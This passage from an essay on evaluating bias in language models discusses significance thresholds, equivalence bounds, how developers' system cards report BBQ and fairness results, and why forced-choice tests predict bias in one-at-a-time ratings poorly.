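VIGNETTE has no such cut-off. Raj and colleagues interpret the sign of each score and mark the statistically significant ones, but treat the meaning of a score's size as dependent on context. This is sensible for a benchmark that covers 167 identities and asks about subjects as different as honesty and rock climbing. But it leaves significance as the only threshold, and significance depends on sample size as well as the size of the bias.

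A threshold on the point estimate alone has a similar problem. Suppose a tester flags every group with a selection frequency below 40% or above 60%. With 22 exposures per group, the rule would flag 29% of groups even if the model picked at random. With 400 exposures, it would flag almost none of them, but it would miss a well-established rate of 58%.

A threshold works better when the tester applies it to the whole interval, as Gillani and Baig did with their equivalence bounds. If the interval crosses a bound, the result is inconclusive, so a test can't pass just because it is small.

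The bounds should depend on the consequences of the decision, including how many people it affects and how much they stand to lose. Someone who misses a parole hearing, for example, loses more than someone who misses a restaurant recommendation. No single set of bounds suits every use of a general-purpose model, so a benchmark's designers are right not to set one. Anyone who deploys the model for a particular decision knows enough to set bounds, and should do so before testing.

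### What developers report

AI companies describe a model's tests and risks at release in a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark with an "unknown" option. It gives accuracy and a bias score for ambiguous questions and for questions with a known answer, but no counts, breakdown by group or intervals. Many of the card's other tables include margins of error. A note under the BBQ tables says that the highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error, which readers cannot calculate.

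A reader can still work out something about the ambiguous questions. If Anthropic used the usual formula on all the questions together, dividing the bias score by the error rate recovers the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers among those that name someone. The last two columns allow for rounding in the published figures:

| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias score, ambiguous | Answers that name someone | Stereotyped share of those answers |
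|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 0.03% | At most 0.05% | At least 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.02% | At most 0.05% | At least 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 0.55% | About 1.4% | About 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 0.10% | At most 0.15% | At least 81% |

In all four models, the rare answers that name someone lean clearly towards the stereotype. For Mythos 5.1 this hardly matters in practice, because if Anthropic ran each of BBQ's roughly 29,000 ambiguous questions once, the model named someone at most 14 times. On the same assumption, Sonnet 5 named someone about 400 times, enough to show that the lean is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic describes the ambiguous scores for the two Mythos models as effectively zero. This is fair as a measure of how often users would see a stereotyped answer, but it does not mean that the models are neutral when they do name someone.

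The scores for questions with a known answer are harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1 answered 89.9% correctly and had a bias score of −0.91%. Anthropic explains that the model is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype. Suppose the correct answer confirms a stereotype in half the questions. If every error was a "cannot be determined", the model was 1.6 percentage points less accurate on that half than on the other. If every error named the wrong person, it was 0.9 points less accurate. The published figures are consistent with both cases, so a reader can't use them to check Anthropic's explanation.

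Reporting the counts would settle this. Jeong and colleagues use nine dimensions, so the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers to the ambiguous questions would take only 27 numbers. The other questions need a fuller table, with correct answers that fit a stereotype counted separately from those that contradict it. Either table would also show whether opposite biases, such as one about age and another about religion, cancel in the overall score.

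BBQ is public, so outsiders can run it themselves, but this would be a new measurement rather than a check of Anthropic's, because small differences in the set-up can change the result. Anthropic notes that it updated its BBQ software before this release, so the scores for older models differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

The same card covers political even-handedness, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing positions. Another Claude model judges whether the two responses are comparable in depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% with a refusal rate of 2.1%, compared with 94.9% and 5.1% for Mythos 5. Publishing the refusal rate beside the main score is good practice, because a model that refused every prompt would treat the two sides alike without helping either. Anthropic has open-sourced the evaluation, so others can repeat it. None of the four statistics applies directly,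 because the model responds to each prompt separately and never chooses between people.

Anthropic's newer *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's bias and integrity results as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. A card for Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews it in detail in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The bias chapter in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 is less than a page long and instead reports a single test, of "first-person fairness". OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* explains that this method examines how responses depend on the user's own name. The original study covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups and 66 tasks, mainly in English and with common American names.

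First-person fairness is arguably closer to what most ChatGPT users experience than a choice between two strangers, but measuring it would not detect bias in whom the model recommends for a job. A model could give Emily and Jamal equally good advice about their own applications, yet consistently choose the same one when a recruiter asks it to pick between them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has no chapter on bias among its first ten, which include robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment. It was the company's newest system card until the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out in November. When a developer drops its chapter on bias, outsiders cannot tell whether a new model is more or less biased than the last one, though the developer may still be testing for it.

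*VIGNETTE* compares well with these cards on this point because other researchers can use its public data and code to recalculate the scores with different corrections and rules for ties.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that companies that build models should study how their decisions affect fairness, or at least disclose enough for outside researchers to do so. Companies that deploy the models are closer to the people affected, so they should evaluate the system in its actual setting. For forced-choice tests, developers would publish counts for standard benchmarks, and a company that uses a model to screen nurses would test it on applications for nursing jobs. The developer's counts can't replace the company's test, because bias in one kind of decision is a poor predictor of bias in another.

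### Systems that rate one person at a time

Many systems, such as a model that screens loan applications one by one, never compare two people. A forced-choice figure should not be used to measure bias in such a system.

Marcuzzi and colleagues' results show how poorly direct comparisons predict a model's separate judgments. In the test of who is more likely to have written a toxic sentence, four models had almost the same gap between men and women in direct comparisons. Their gaps on isolated questions, calculated from the published differences, ranged from 15 points to 91:

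| Model | Gap, direct comparison (points) | Gap, isolated questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 98 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97 | 83 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 15 |

Forced-choice figures are not a safe upper limit on bias either, because when the same test compared racial groups, the models leaned more strongly towards White people on isolated questions than on forced-choice ones.

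The size of a bias also depends on what happens to the ratings. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100 and gives each woman one point more than an otherwise identical man. Within each gender, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points. This small bias produces three quite different figures:

- In a test with identical pairs, the woman scores higher every time, so women's selection frequency is 100%.
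- In a mixed pool with equal qualifications on average, a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time.
- If a lender approves everyone above the pool's average, it approves about 52% of women and 48% of men.

The lender should report the approval rates, because its applicants do not compete with each other. The 100% figure would seriously exaggerate the difference between groups. An employer that ranks the same scores to fill a few places should report each group's selection rate at the actual cut-off. The test with identical pairs still shows which way the model breaks ties, but not how many hiring decisions those ties affect.

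Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend that researchers use direct comparisons as a stress test and that companies replace them with isolated questions where possible. The advice to companies is reasonable for a lender or an image captioner. It helps an employer with one vacancy much less, because someone still has to compare the ratings, and a one-point gap may decide who gets the job. Such an employer should test the whole procedure, from the model's ratings to the final choice.
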